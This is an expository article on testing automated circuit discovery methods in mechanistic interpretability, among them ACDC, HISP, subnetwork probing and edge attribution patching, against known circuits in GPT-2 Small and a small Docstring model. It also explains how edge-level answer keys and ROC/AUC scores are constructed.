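# Testing automated circuit discovery against known circuits

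## Circuits, and how search methods rank a model's connections

Automated circuit discovery is a family of search methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections between its parts, but a single behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, may depend on only a small share of them. The components and connections that carry out a behaviour are called its circuit. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on one component after another. Automated methods instead use a program that takes a model and a behaviour and returns the connections that seem to matter. Researchers usually check whether it returns the right ones by running it on a behaviour whose circuit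 is already known.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. A fixed function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The transformer computes the logits through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small ordinary neural networks) transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

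These components all read from and write to a shared running total called the residual stream, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues explain in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The stream starts as x₀, a vector for each position that encodes the token and its place in the text. Attention layer i reads the current value xᵢ, sums the outputs of its heads into yᵢ, and updates the stream to xᵢ + yᵢ. An MLP layer adds its output in the same way. Because layers only add to the stream, a head in layer 9 reads x₀ plus the output of every head and MLP layer below it.

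Because of that sum, the graph has connections between layers that are far apart. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 without going through any component in layers 3 to 8, because its output is still one of the terms in the later head's input. The software keeps only the running total, which hides these direct routes, but the arithmetic is the same as if a separate wire ran from each component to every later one. Each component is called a node, and each wire is called an edge. The token embeddings are the first node and the logits are the last.

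The number of edges grows quickly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 for GPT-2 Small. Each attention head reads the residual stream three times, once each for its query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Counting every earlier node as a source for each of these readings gives 31,320 edges into heads, and the total also includes 1,014 edges into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923 for the same model because its graph also treats each head's query, key and value computations as nodes, which adds three edges per head.

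Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, so that the same head could have different roles at different positions in a sentence. Other researchers use single neurons as nodes. A circuit is a subset of a particular graph, so two circuits for the same behaviour are hard to compare if their graphs divide the model differently. Testing every subset to find the best one is infeasible, because a graph with 32,491 edges has 2 to the power 32,491 subsets.

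### One prompt and its corrupted twin

The behaviour researchers have used most often is indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 Small nearly always prefers it. The standard measure of that preference is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

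Finding which parts of the model produce the preference requires a second prompt without the cue that triggers it. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The sentence keeps its length and grammar, but neither Mary nor John is now the more likely recipient. When Hanna and colleagues tested prompts of this kind, the model's average logit difference dropped from 3.80 on the originals to 0.03 on the altered versions. The original is called the clean prompt, and the altered version is called the corrupted prompt.

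Activation patching puts the two together. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a given prompt, and the technique, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it, overwrites activations in one run of the model with stored activations from another. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
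2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace the output of one component with the stored value, let everything downstream recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

Suppose the component is a head whose output carries the information that "John" has occurred twice. The corrupted prompt doesn't repeat the name, so the stored value lacks that information, and pasting it in lowers the logit difference. If the head's output instead carries only the information that the scene is a store, it is much the same on both prompts, and the swap changes almost nothing. Patching therefore finds the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, a narrower set than the parts the model needs to finish the sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

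The swap can also run the other way. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes pasting an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. This tests whether one activation is enough to produce a behaviour. The circuit searches below mostly paste corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour persists without a given part.

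Patching an edge is more selective than patching a node. Because node v reads a sum, it is possible to replace only the term that comes from node u and leave u's contribution to every other node alone. Hanna and colleagues write the input to v as

Σ over edges e = (u, v) of [ iₑ · z_u + (1 − iₑ) · z′_u ]

where z_u is u's output in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and iₑ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every iₑ at 1 the formula gives the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every iₑ at 0 it gives the model on the corrupted one. Anything between is a run of a circuit: the chosen edges carry live information, and all the others carry what they would have carried on the twin. There is one subtlety. The value z_u need not equal u's output on an undisturbed clean run, because u itself may already be reading some corrupted inputs.

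### Three ways to ablate

Using the twin's value is one of three common ways to ablate a component, or remove its information from the computation. The crudest is zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing that offset can disrupt them even if the head has nothing to do with the behaviour. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation.

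Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would keep the fact that a name is repeated, which is a good part of what the model needs to solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed fixed.

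The third way is resampling ablation, the swap described above, which takes the replacement from one other prompt. Mueller and colleagues note an advantage of resampling, which is that the component only takes values it would produce on some actual input. Replacing with zero or an average doesn't guarantee this. Conmy and colleagues chose resampling because more interpretability projects had used it, though they also ran their experiments with zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats all of these methods as variants of activation patching, as do most papers.

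There is a choice of measuring stick as well. The logit difference looks at two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and it has no natural ceiling at the full model's value. GPT-2 Small contains some heads that push against the right name, and a search that cuts them off can end with a circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. In an early experiment with a search that maximised the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues saw the remaining subgraph's value range from 1.5 to 5.0 in the course of a single run. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares whole output distributions. For the full model's distribution P and the circuit's distribution Q it is

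D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over tokens t of P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as for falling short. It also doesn't require specifying a right and a wrong answer, so it applies to any next-token behaviour.

### Why a search needs a known answer

Given a network, some prompts and a setting, a search method always returns a set of edges, but nothing in the set shows whether it is correct. One can run the set as a circuit and check that it reproduces the behaviour, but many different sets may do so. Conmy and colleagues tested whether search methods find circuits where none exist. They shuffled the weights inside each layer of a trained network so that it no longer showed the behaviour, then used the methods to look for a subgraph of the shuffled network whose output matched the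 original network's. Two of the three methods improved the match with zero ablation, and one of those two also did so to some extent with corrupted activations. They took this as a sign that those two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

Every method also takes shortcuts, because a complete search is impossible, and it is hard to judge from a method's results alone how much error a shortcut introduces. The direct way to check is to run the method on a model whose circuit is already known, because researchers either worked it out by hand or built the model to contain it. They can then check each edge to see whether the method got it right.

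Each search method has a setting that controls how much of the model it keeps. Comparing a single list of edges from each method would be a poor test. If one method's setting kept few edges and another's kept many, the comparison would mostly measure the settings. Researchers therefore run each method across a range of settings, which gives either a ranking of edges from most to least important or a family of circuits of different sizes. The methods differ in how they produce these rankings or families.

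### ACDC: cutting edges from the output backwards

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts with the entire graph and cuts edges from it. Conmy and colleagues modelled it on the manual method, in which researchers start at the output, work out which incoming edges matter, then move to the nodes at the other end of those edges and repeat. G denotes the full model, and H denotes what remains of it at a given point in the search. Running H on a clean prompt means running the whole model on that prompt, but giving every cut edge the value it has on the matching corrupted prompt. The loop then goes as follows.

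1. Set H equal to G, and put the nodes in order from output to input.
2. Take the next node v and go through its incoming edges one at a time.
3. Cut the edge provisionally, which gives H_new, and run H_new on the prompts.
4. If D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ, make the cut permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
5. When v has no more incoming edges to test, move to the next node.

Here τ is a positive threshold that the user picks in advance, and both divergences are averages over the set of prompts. On the IOI prompts, the loop starts at the logits and tests the direct edge from each head and MLP layer in turn. A head that writes nothing useful directly to the output loses that edge. If it also loses its edges to every other node, nothing that enters it can reach the output. When the loop reaches that head, removing any of its input edges leaves the divergence exactly unchanged, so the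 loop removes them all, and whole branches of the graph are removed this way.

The removal rule compares H_new with the current H, not with the full model, so whether a cut passes depends on the cuts before it. The final circuit's divergence from the full model is the sum of the changes from each accepted cut. After n cuts, this divergence must be below n times τ, which is a weak guarantee when n is in the tens of thousands. A cut that brings H closer to the full model always passes because it lowers the divergence.

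Each test depends on the cuts before it, so the order of testing can change the result. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) acts as an OR gate, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if only x is set to 0, because y is enough by itself, but it falls to 0 if both are set to 0. If ACDC tests x first, cutting x leaves the output unchanged, so ACDC removes it permanently. Cutting y then drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that contains such a gate, and ACDC recovered only one of the two inputs. It would have recovered the other if the order had been reversed. Real models have similar redundancy. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that take over a task only when the heads that normally do it are disabled.

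Varying the threshold τ traces a curve. A low threshold keeps any edge with a detectable effect, and raising it leaves only the edges whose removal does serious damage. On Docstring, a task in which a small model with 1,377 edges completes argument names in Python documentation, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. Each value of τ requires a new run, which tests the edges one forward pass (one evaluation of the model, from input to output) at a time. One coarse IOI run, which did not split heads into query, key and value, took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges in the finer graph sometimes took several hours.

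### HISP: a gradient for every head

The second method began as a way to make models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know which attention heads a trained model could do without. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask variable ξ_h, which is 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent, and asked how sensitive the model's loss L (its error on the task) is to that variable:

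I_h = average over inputs x of | ∂L(x) / ∂ξ_h | = average over x of | Att_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L(x) / ∂Att_h(x) |

Att_h(x) is the head's output. The second expression follows from the first by the chain rule, since changing ξ_h scales the head's output. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others might get a low score because the two effects would cancel in the average. Michel and colleagues also normalised the scores within each layer. One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) give the scores of all the heads at once, and pruning then removes the least important heads first. Conmy and colleagues call the method HISP, for head importance score for pruning.

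As it stands, the formula measures a movement towards zero ablation. To set HISP beside ACDC, Conmy and colleagues let the mask slide between the clean output and the corrupted one, so that the component outputs ξ · C(x) + (1 − ξ) · C(x′). The derivative with respect to ξ then involves the difference of the two outputs:

I_C = average over prompt pairs of | ( C(x) − C(x′) )ᵀ · ∂F(x) / ∂C(x) |

F is the chosen measure of the behaviour, and C can be any component with a gradient, so the score also applies to MLP layers and to the separate query, key and value computations of a head. One computation ranks all the components, and each point on the curve corresponds to keeping a different number, k, of the top-ranked ones.

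HISP ranks nodes rather than individual edges. To get edges from it, Conmy and colleagues included every edge between two surviving nodes. The circuit therefore includes the edge between two important heads even if they never exchange any information.

### Subnetwork probing: a mask learned by gradient descent

Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush devised subnetwork probing to study what language models know. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), they searched a pre-trained model for a subnetwork that could already perform a given linguistic task. They multiplied each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and learned the mask values by gradient descent.

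An on/off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the mask has to be soft during training. Each value Z comes from a random draw. Take U uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

S = σ( ( log( U / (1 − U) ) + θ ) / β )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, θ is the number that training adjusts for this weight, and β controls how sharp the switch is. Then stretch S a little past both ends of the range and clip it:

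Z = min( 1, max( 0, S · (ζ − γ) + γ ) )

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), a later application of the method, fixes ζ at 1.1 and γ at −0.1. With those values any S below about 0.08 becomes exactly 0 and any S above about 0.92 becomes exactly 1. The mask can therefore switch things fully off while remaining smooth enough to train. The quantity that training minimises has two terms:

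average task loss with the mask applied + λ · (expected number of non-zero mask entries)

The first term rewards a subnetwork that works, and the second penalizes every part it uses. At the end, the method rounds each mask value to 0 or 1.

Conmy and colleagues made three changes to adapt Cao, Sanh and Rush's method to circuit search. They dropped the small classifier trained on top of the model. They replaced the task loss with the KL divergence from the full model, to match ACDC's objective. They also applied the mask to activations instead of weights. A mask value of 1 gives the clean activation, 0 gives the corrupted one, and values in between blend the two.

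Varying the penalty weight λ traces the curve. In one experiment it ranged from 0.01, which barely penalizes extra parts, to 250. As with ACDC, each setting needs its own training run and yields its own circuit. As with HISP, the mask covers nodes, and the circuit includes every edge between the nodes that remain. In principle, adjusting every part at once should help with joint effects that one-at-a-time tests miss. It did not help much on the OR gate, where subnetwork probing found only one of the two inputs and included several nodes that don't belong in the circuit. The penalty favors dropping one input of a redundant pair, since the other is enough.

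### Edge activation patching, the exact score

The most direct way to rank edges is to patch each one separately and record what happens. Exact edge activation patching gives edge E the score

| L( x_clean given E = e_corr ) − L( x_clean ) |

where L is now any measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and e_corr is the value that the edge carries on the corrupted prompt. Sorting the edges by this score and keeping the top k yields a circuit for every k.

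ACDC also patches one edge at a time, but in a graph from which it has already removed edges. Exact patching returns to the intact model before each patch, so its scores do not depend on the order in which edges are tested. However, it gives both inputs to the OR gate a score of zero, because cutting x or y alone changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out mathematically which interactions patching one site at a time cannot detect in idealised networks with two sites, and the answer depends on the operation that connects the sites.

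The more immediate difficulty is the amount of computation. The method needs a forward pass for every edge, and larger models have both more edges and slower passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, had enough compute to run it on the small Docstring model but not on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would take more than a week to run, so they dropped this one for their larger models.

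### EAP: the same score from one gradient

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all of those scores together. It rests on attribution patching, an approximation that Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 and that Syed and colleagues turned into a circuit search. The idea is the first-order Taylor expansion from elementary calculus: for a small step δ, f(e + δ) is roughly f(e) plus δ times the slope of f at e. Treat the output measure L as a function of the value that one edge carries, start from the clean value e_clean, and take the step that leads to e_corr:

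L( x_clean given E = e_corr ) ≈ L( x_clean ) + ( e_corr − e_clean )ᵀ · ∂L / ∂e_clean

Subtract L(x_clean) from both sides. The left-hand side becomes the change that exact patching would measure, and what remains on the right is the estimate:

( e_corr − e_clean )ᵀ · ∂L / ∂e_clean

Its absolute value, averaged over the prompt pairs, is the edge's score.

EAP needs only three passes because a node's input from the residual stream is the sum of the edges that enter it. Nudging any one of those edges has the same effect as nudging the sum, so the gradient for an edge from u to v is the gradient with respect to v's input, whichever node u is. One backward pass gives that gradient for every v, and two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, give the two values for every u. Each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 scores then comes from multiplying two stored vectors. Exact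 patching would need 32,491 further passes to score the same edges, but EAP's scores are estimates, and often rough ones. Varying k, the number of top-scoring edges to keep, traces the curve.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' outputs, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. EAP takes the gradient of its measure at the point where nothing has yet been patched. The two outputs are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and every edge receives a score of zero. ACDC and exact patching avoid this problem because they carry out the patch before measuring the divergence. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific measures, such as the logit difference for IOI, so EAP's user has to specify beforehand what counts as a right and a wrong answer.

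### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along the way

A flat slope can mislead EAP even with a suitable measure. Suppose the output climbs steeply as an edge's value moves from corrupted toward clean, but levels off before the edge reaches its clean value. The edge makes a large difference to the output, but the slope at the clean value is close to zero, so the EAP score is too. This is called saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing in language models, warns that plain EAP tends to return broken circuits for this reason, with key intermediate nodes missing.

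Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for judging which parts of an input matter to a network. Their variant, EAP-IG, takes the slope at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one and averages. Nobody can blend the words "John" and "Sally", but their embeddings are vectors, and vectors blend easily. With z for the clean prompt's embeddings and z′ for the corrupted prompt's, the score of the edge from u to v is

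( z′_u − z_u ) · (1/m) · Σ for k = 1 to m of ∂L / ∂(input of v), with the model run on z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

The first factor is the same as in EAP. With m = 1, the only point on the path is the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5 after finding that any number of steps above two gave circuits of similar quality. With five steps, the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but still far less than exact patching.

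Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable again. The model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean prompt, so the divergence is above zero and its slope is generally nonzero. Only the last of the five points contributes nothing, because it is the clean prompt.

On the OR gate, EAP-IG gives both inputs a nonzero score, unlike the other methods. It moves x and y together from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. At 0.2 and 0.4 the expression inside the ReLU is positive and the slope is 1, while at 0.6, 0.8 and 1 it is negative and the slope is 0, so each input gets a score of 0.4 in size. Plain EAP uses only the slope at the last point and gives both inputs zero. Exact patching also gives them zero, so here EAP-IG estimates the exact score less accurately than plain EAP but is a better guide to the circuit. More steps would not bring EAP-IG and exact patching together,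 because EAP-IG's path changes the whole prompt at once, whereas exact patching changes a single edge.

A second version of the method blends activations inside the model instead of the input embeddings. Mueller and colleagues call the two versions EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. EAP-IG-activations must process the model one layer at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps.

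### From scores to circuits

EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching each give every edge a score. Turning those scores into a circuit takes two more decisions, one of which is whether to rank edges by absolute or signed score. Cutting an edge can lower the logit difference or raise it, as happens with heads that favor the wrong name. Those heads belong in a circuit meant to explain everything the model does on the task, so the ranking should use absolute scores. If the aim is instead a circuit that performs well, the ranking should use signed scores, with the helpful edges first. Mueller and colleagues use both rankings, for different purposes.

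The other decision is how to choose edges using their scores. Syed and colleagues take the top k. The resulting circuit can include a head's high-scoring outgoing edges but none of its incoming ones, in which case the head receives only corrupted input and including it has no effect. Hanna and colleagues avoid some of this with a greedy search. They start from the logits and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into nodes already included. Every node added this way has a path to the output, though not necessarily one from the input.

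| Method | Scores | Basis of the score | What varies along the curve | New run for each point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | edges | exact effect of a cut on the remaining subgraph | threshold τ | yes |
| HISP | nodes | gradient on the clean prompt | number of nodes kept | no |
| Subnetwork probing | nodes | mask learned in training | penalty weight λ | yes |
| Exact edge activation patching | edges | exact effect of a patch on the full model | number of edges kept | no |
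| EAP | edges | gradient on the clean prompt | number of edges kept | no |
| EAP-IG | edges | gradient averaged between the two prompts | number of edges kept | no |

When a method ranks edges once and keeps the top k, each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. For example, the top 200 edges include the top 100. ACDC and subnetwork probing do not guarantee this. With a looser threshold, ACDC makes a different sequence of cuts, so the larger circuit may lack an edge that the smaller one had.

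## From a published circuit to a ROC score

To score a search method against a known circuit, a researcher needs a label for every edge in the model that says whether the edge is in the circuit. Papers usually give only a diagram, with a few boxes that each stand for a group of attention heads and some arrows between the boxes. Conmy and colleagues turned three such diagrams into edge labels, for the tasks IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. They had to decide several things that the diagrams don't specify, and their decisions affect every score that uses these labels.

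### The IOI answer key

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", two sets of heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The other set works in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went". Both sets store the position of the first "John" at the second "John". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy that information to the final word, "to", where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

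The last two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Backup name movers take over the copying when researchers knock out the regular name movers. *Ioi official*, a page in the documentation of the open-source circuit discovery library auto_circuit, lists all the heads. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

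| Class | Heads | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | 8 |

The arrows in the diagram join classes of heads, but an answer key needs edges between individual heads. Wherever an arrow joins two classes, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in the first to every head in the second. The arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers becomes 12 edges into the name movers' query inputs. Wang and colleagues had measured how each S-inhibition head affects the queries of the name movers taken together, so their experiment does not show which of the 12 pairs matter. The arrow from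 the induction heads to the S-inhibition heads becomes 32 edges because Conmy and colleagues included both the key and value inputs of each receiving head, although Wang and colleagues had found that the value inputs mattered most.

The MLP layers required a larger decision, because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left a precise study of the MLPs to future work. When they traced a direct path from one head to another, they let it pass through any MLP layers in between, so the MLPs were in effect part of the connection between heads. In the graph that Conmy and colleagues searched, each MLP layer is a node with its own edges, and each edge needs a label. They counted all the connections among the MLP layers, the 26 heads, the embeddings and the logits as part of the circuit.

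The answer key has 1,041 edges out of 32,923, or about 3 percent. Applying the rule to the list of heads gives only 182 edges that join heads to one another, to the embeddings or to the logits. Another 780 begin or end at an MLP layer, and 78 lie inside the heads, linking each head's query, key and value computations to its output. The remaining edge is presumably the direct one from the embeddings to the logits. Three quarters of the answer key therefore involves MLP layers, which the original study did not examine in detail.

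By the same arithmetic, 336 of the 1,041 edges attach to the eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues say they chose these heads arbitrarily, keeping those that belonged to no other group and whose effect exceeded 2 percent after the regular name movers were knocked out. A search for parts with a large effect on an ordinary run is unlikely to return many of these edges, and its score falls for each one it leaves out.

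### The Greater-Than answer key

The second circuit also comes from GPT-2 Small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model tends to continue with a two-digit ending above 32, which makes the war end after it began. Conmy and colleagues measure this behaviour as the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. In the circuit, attention heads pass on information about the starting year, and the last MLP layers raise the probability of every later year.

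This diagram has fewer and broader groups: three heads in the first layer, the early MLP layers, a set of heads in the middle layers, and the late MLP layers 8 to 11. Conmy and colleagues again connected the groups member by member. Within each group, they also connected the MLP layers to one another, but not the heads.

The query inputs of the middle heads were difficult to label. In the circuit of Hanna, Liu and Variengien, these queries receive all the output of earlier layers, including output from components that aren't named in the circuit. Labelling all the edges into these queries as part of the circuit would have made them more than half of the answer key. Conmy and colleagues compromised by adding only the edges from earlier MLP layers. The code in auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official* does the same because, according to a comment, the full set would be "A LOT of edges".

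The answer key has 262 edges, about 0.8 percent of the graph. Because of the compromise, it differs from the circuit in the original paper. For example, an edge from an early head outside the named groups to the query of a middle head carried its normal signal in the original circuit, but the answer key labels it "no". If a search method returns that edge, it counts as a false positive.

### The Docstring answer key

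The third circuit comes from a much smaller model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The prompt is the start of a Python function with arguments such as "files", "obj", "state", "size", "shape" and "option", followed by documentation that describes them in order. After lines for "state" and "size", the model should name "shape". In the final step, two heads in the last layer attend to the argument names in the function's definition and copy one of them.

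The circuit's original authors tested a set of eight heads with all the connections between them, which comes to 464 edges in the graph that Conmy and colleagues used. They also proposed a much smaller set of connections that they thought produced most of the behavior, but no one had tested it, as they had no software for switching single edges on and off. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt this smaller set from the written description and used it as the answer key. It has 37 of the model's 1,377 edges, although one passage of their paper gives 39. They left out two of the eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, which they say are not relevant on these prompts.

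The Docstring answer key is thus the most specific of the three, and as a list of edges it began as a conjecture.

### The same circuits with other counts

Another group can start from the same papers and arrive at a different list of edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues used the same three published circuits as references in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), a study of how researchers evaluate circuits, but none of their edge counts matches the earlier ones.

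| Circuit | Edges in Conmy and colleagues | Edges in Geng and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 | 78 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 | 27 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 | 13 |

Much of the gap probably comes from how edges are counted. The graph that Conmy and colleagues used counts three internal edges per head, which for 26 heads gives 78, exactly the difference in the table. The difference of 27 for Greater-Than would fit nine heads. The 13 for Docstring is not a multiple of three, so it needs another explanation. Perhaps the answer key includes these internal edges only for the inputs a head uses.

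If that is right, the two versions of the IOI circuit describe the same computation, and the choice between them should change scores only slightly. Other choices change the answer key much more. The auto_circuit library also offers an IOI version that drops every MLP layer except the first, on the grounds that most of the MLP edges are probably unimportant. The rule that gives 963 edges would give fewer than 300 for this version.

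The library has a third, larger version of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating whole heads, which left every edge active unless it started at a head outside the circuit. To reproduce their measurements, auto_circuit includes all the active edges. This version has 6,540 of the graph's 32,491 edges, nearly seven times as many as the version Geng and colleagues used, for the same 26 heads.

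Converting between nodes and edges can have an even larger effect. Besides the published circuits, Geng and colleagues used circuits from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to carry out specified computations. InterpBench defines and evaluates each circuit by its nodes. For one task, translating the listed circuit directly into edges gave 30 edges, but this left out signals that the nodes send when InterpBench runs the circuit. To reproduce the benchmark's outputs, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of every listed node, which raised the count to 587.

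Another choice is whether to distinguish token positions. Wang and colleagues counted each head at each position as a separate node, which makes the IOI circuit 1.1 percent of the possible nodes. Without positions, the circuit contains 18 percent of the heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, also describe the IOI circuit as a graph that applies to a specific sequence of tokens. The answer keys of Conmy and colleagues instead have one label per edge for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that such a circuit must include an edge at every position or at none.

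Merging positions loses information about the Docstring circuit, in which head 1.4 has two functions at two places in the prompt. The original researchers could tell these functions apart because they treated each position separately. In the graph without positions, head 1.4 is a single node, so both functions share the same edges. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save computation, since the prompts are long.

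### True-positive and false-positive rates

Once every edge has a label, a search method's output is a set of guesses about those labels. An edge that the method selects is a true positive if it belongs to the reference circuit and a false positive if it does not. Two rates summarise how the method did:

true-positive rate = reference edges selected / all reference edges

false-positive rate = other edges selected / all other edges

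For IOI the two denominators are 1,041 and 31,882. Conmy and colleagues chose these rates because they wanted to know whether a method finds the parts that implement the behaviour and whether it avoids parts that play no role in it. Neither rate is informative by itself, because a method can get a true-positive rate of 1 by returning the entire model, or a false-positive rate of 0 by returning nothing.

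Each setting of the method produces one circuit and therefore one pair of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the method selects nothing, and ends at the top right, where it selects everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the results across all settings in a single number. It equals 1 if the method ranks every reference edge above every other edge, and it averages 0.5 for a random ranking. A value below 0.5 means that reference edges tend to come late in the ranking.

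### Ten edges

A small example makes the area easier to interpret. Suppose a model has ten edges, of which four belong to the reference circuit (R) and six do not (N). A search method ranks them, from most to least important, as R N R R N N R N N N. Keeping one more edge at a time gives these rates:

| Edges kept | Newest edge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0.25 | 0 |
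| 2 | N | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | R | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | R | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | N | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6 | N | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 7 | R | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | N | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | N | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | N | 1 | 1 |

Every R moves the curve up by a quarter, and every N moves it right by a sixth. The area under the curve therefore consists of six strips, one for each N, and each strip is as tall as the true-positive rate at that point. The heights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the AUC is their average, 0.79.

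The height of a strip is also the share of reference edges that rank above that strip's N. The average height over all the Ns is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. Counting pairs confirms this. Four Rs and six Ns make 24 pairs. The first R ranks above all six Ns, the second and third above five each, and the last above three, so 19 pairs are in the right order, and 19/24 is 0.79.

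The IOI answer key has about 33 million such pairs, but the AUC means the same thing. It depends only on the order of the edges, so a method gets the same AUC whether its top edge scores a hundred times higher than the next one or nearly the same.

### When a method returns only a few circuits

The example assumes a full ranking of edges, as EAP provides. A sweep of ACDC or subnetwork probing gives only one circuit per run, so the ROC curve has gaps between the points. Suppose a method returns only two circuits for the ten-edge model, one with the top edge from the ranking above and one with the top four. With the false-positive rate first and the true-positive rate second, the known points are (0, 0.25) and (0.17, 0.75), plus the corners of the plot at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the curve depends on how one interpolates between these points.

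Connecting the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.81. This treats the edges in each gap between points as arriving in random order, so each pair of one R and one N from the same gap counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

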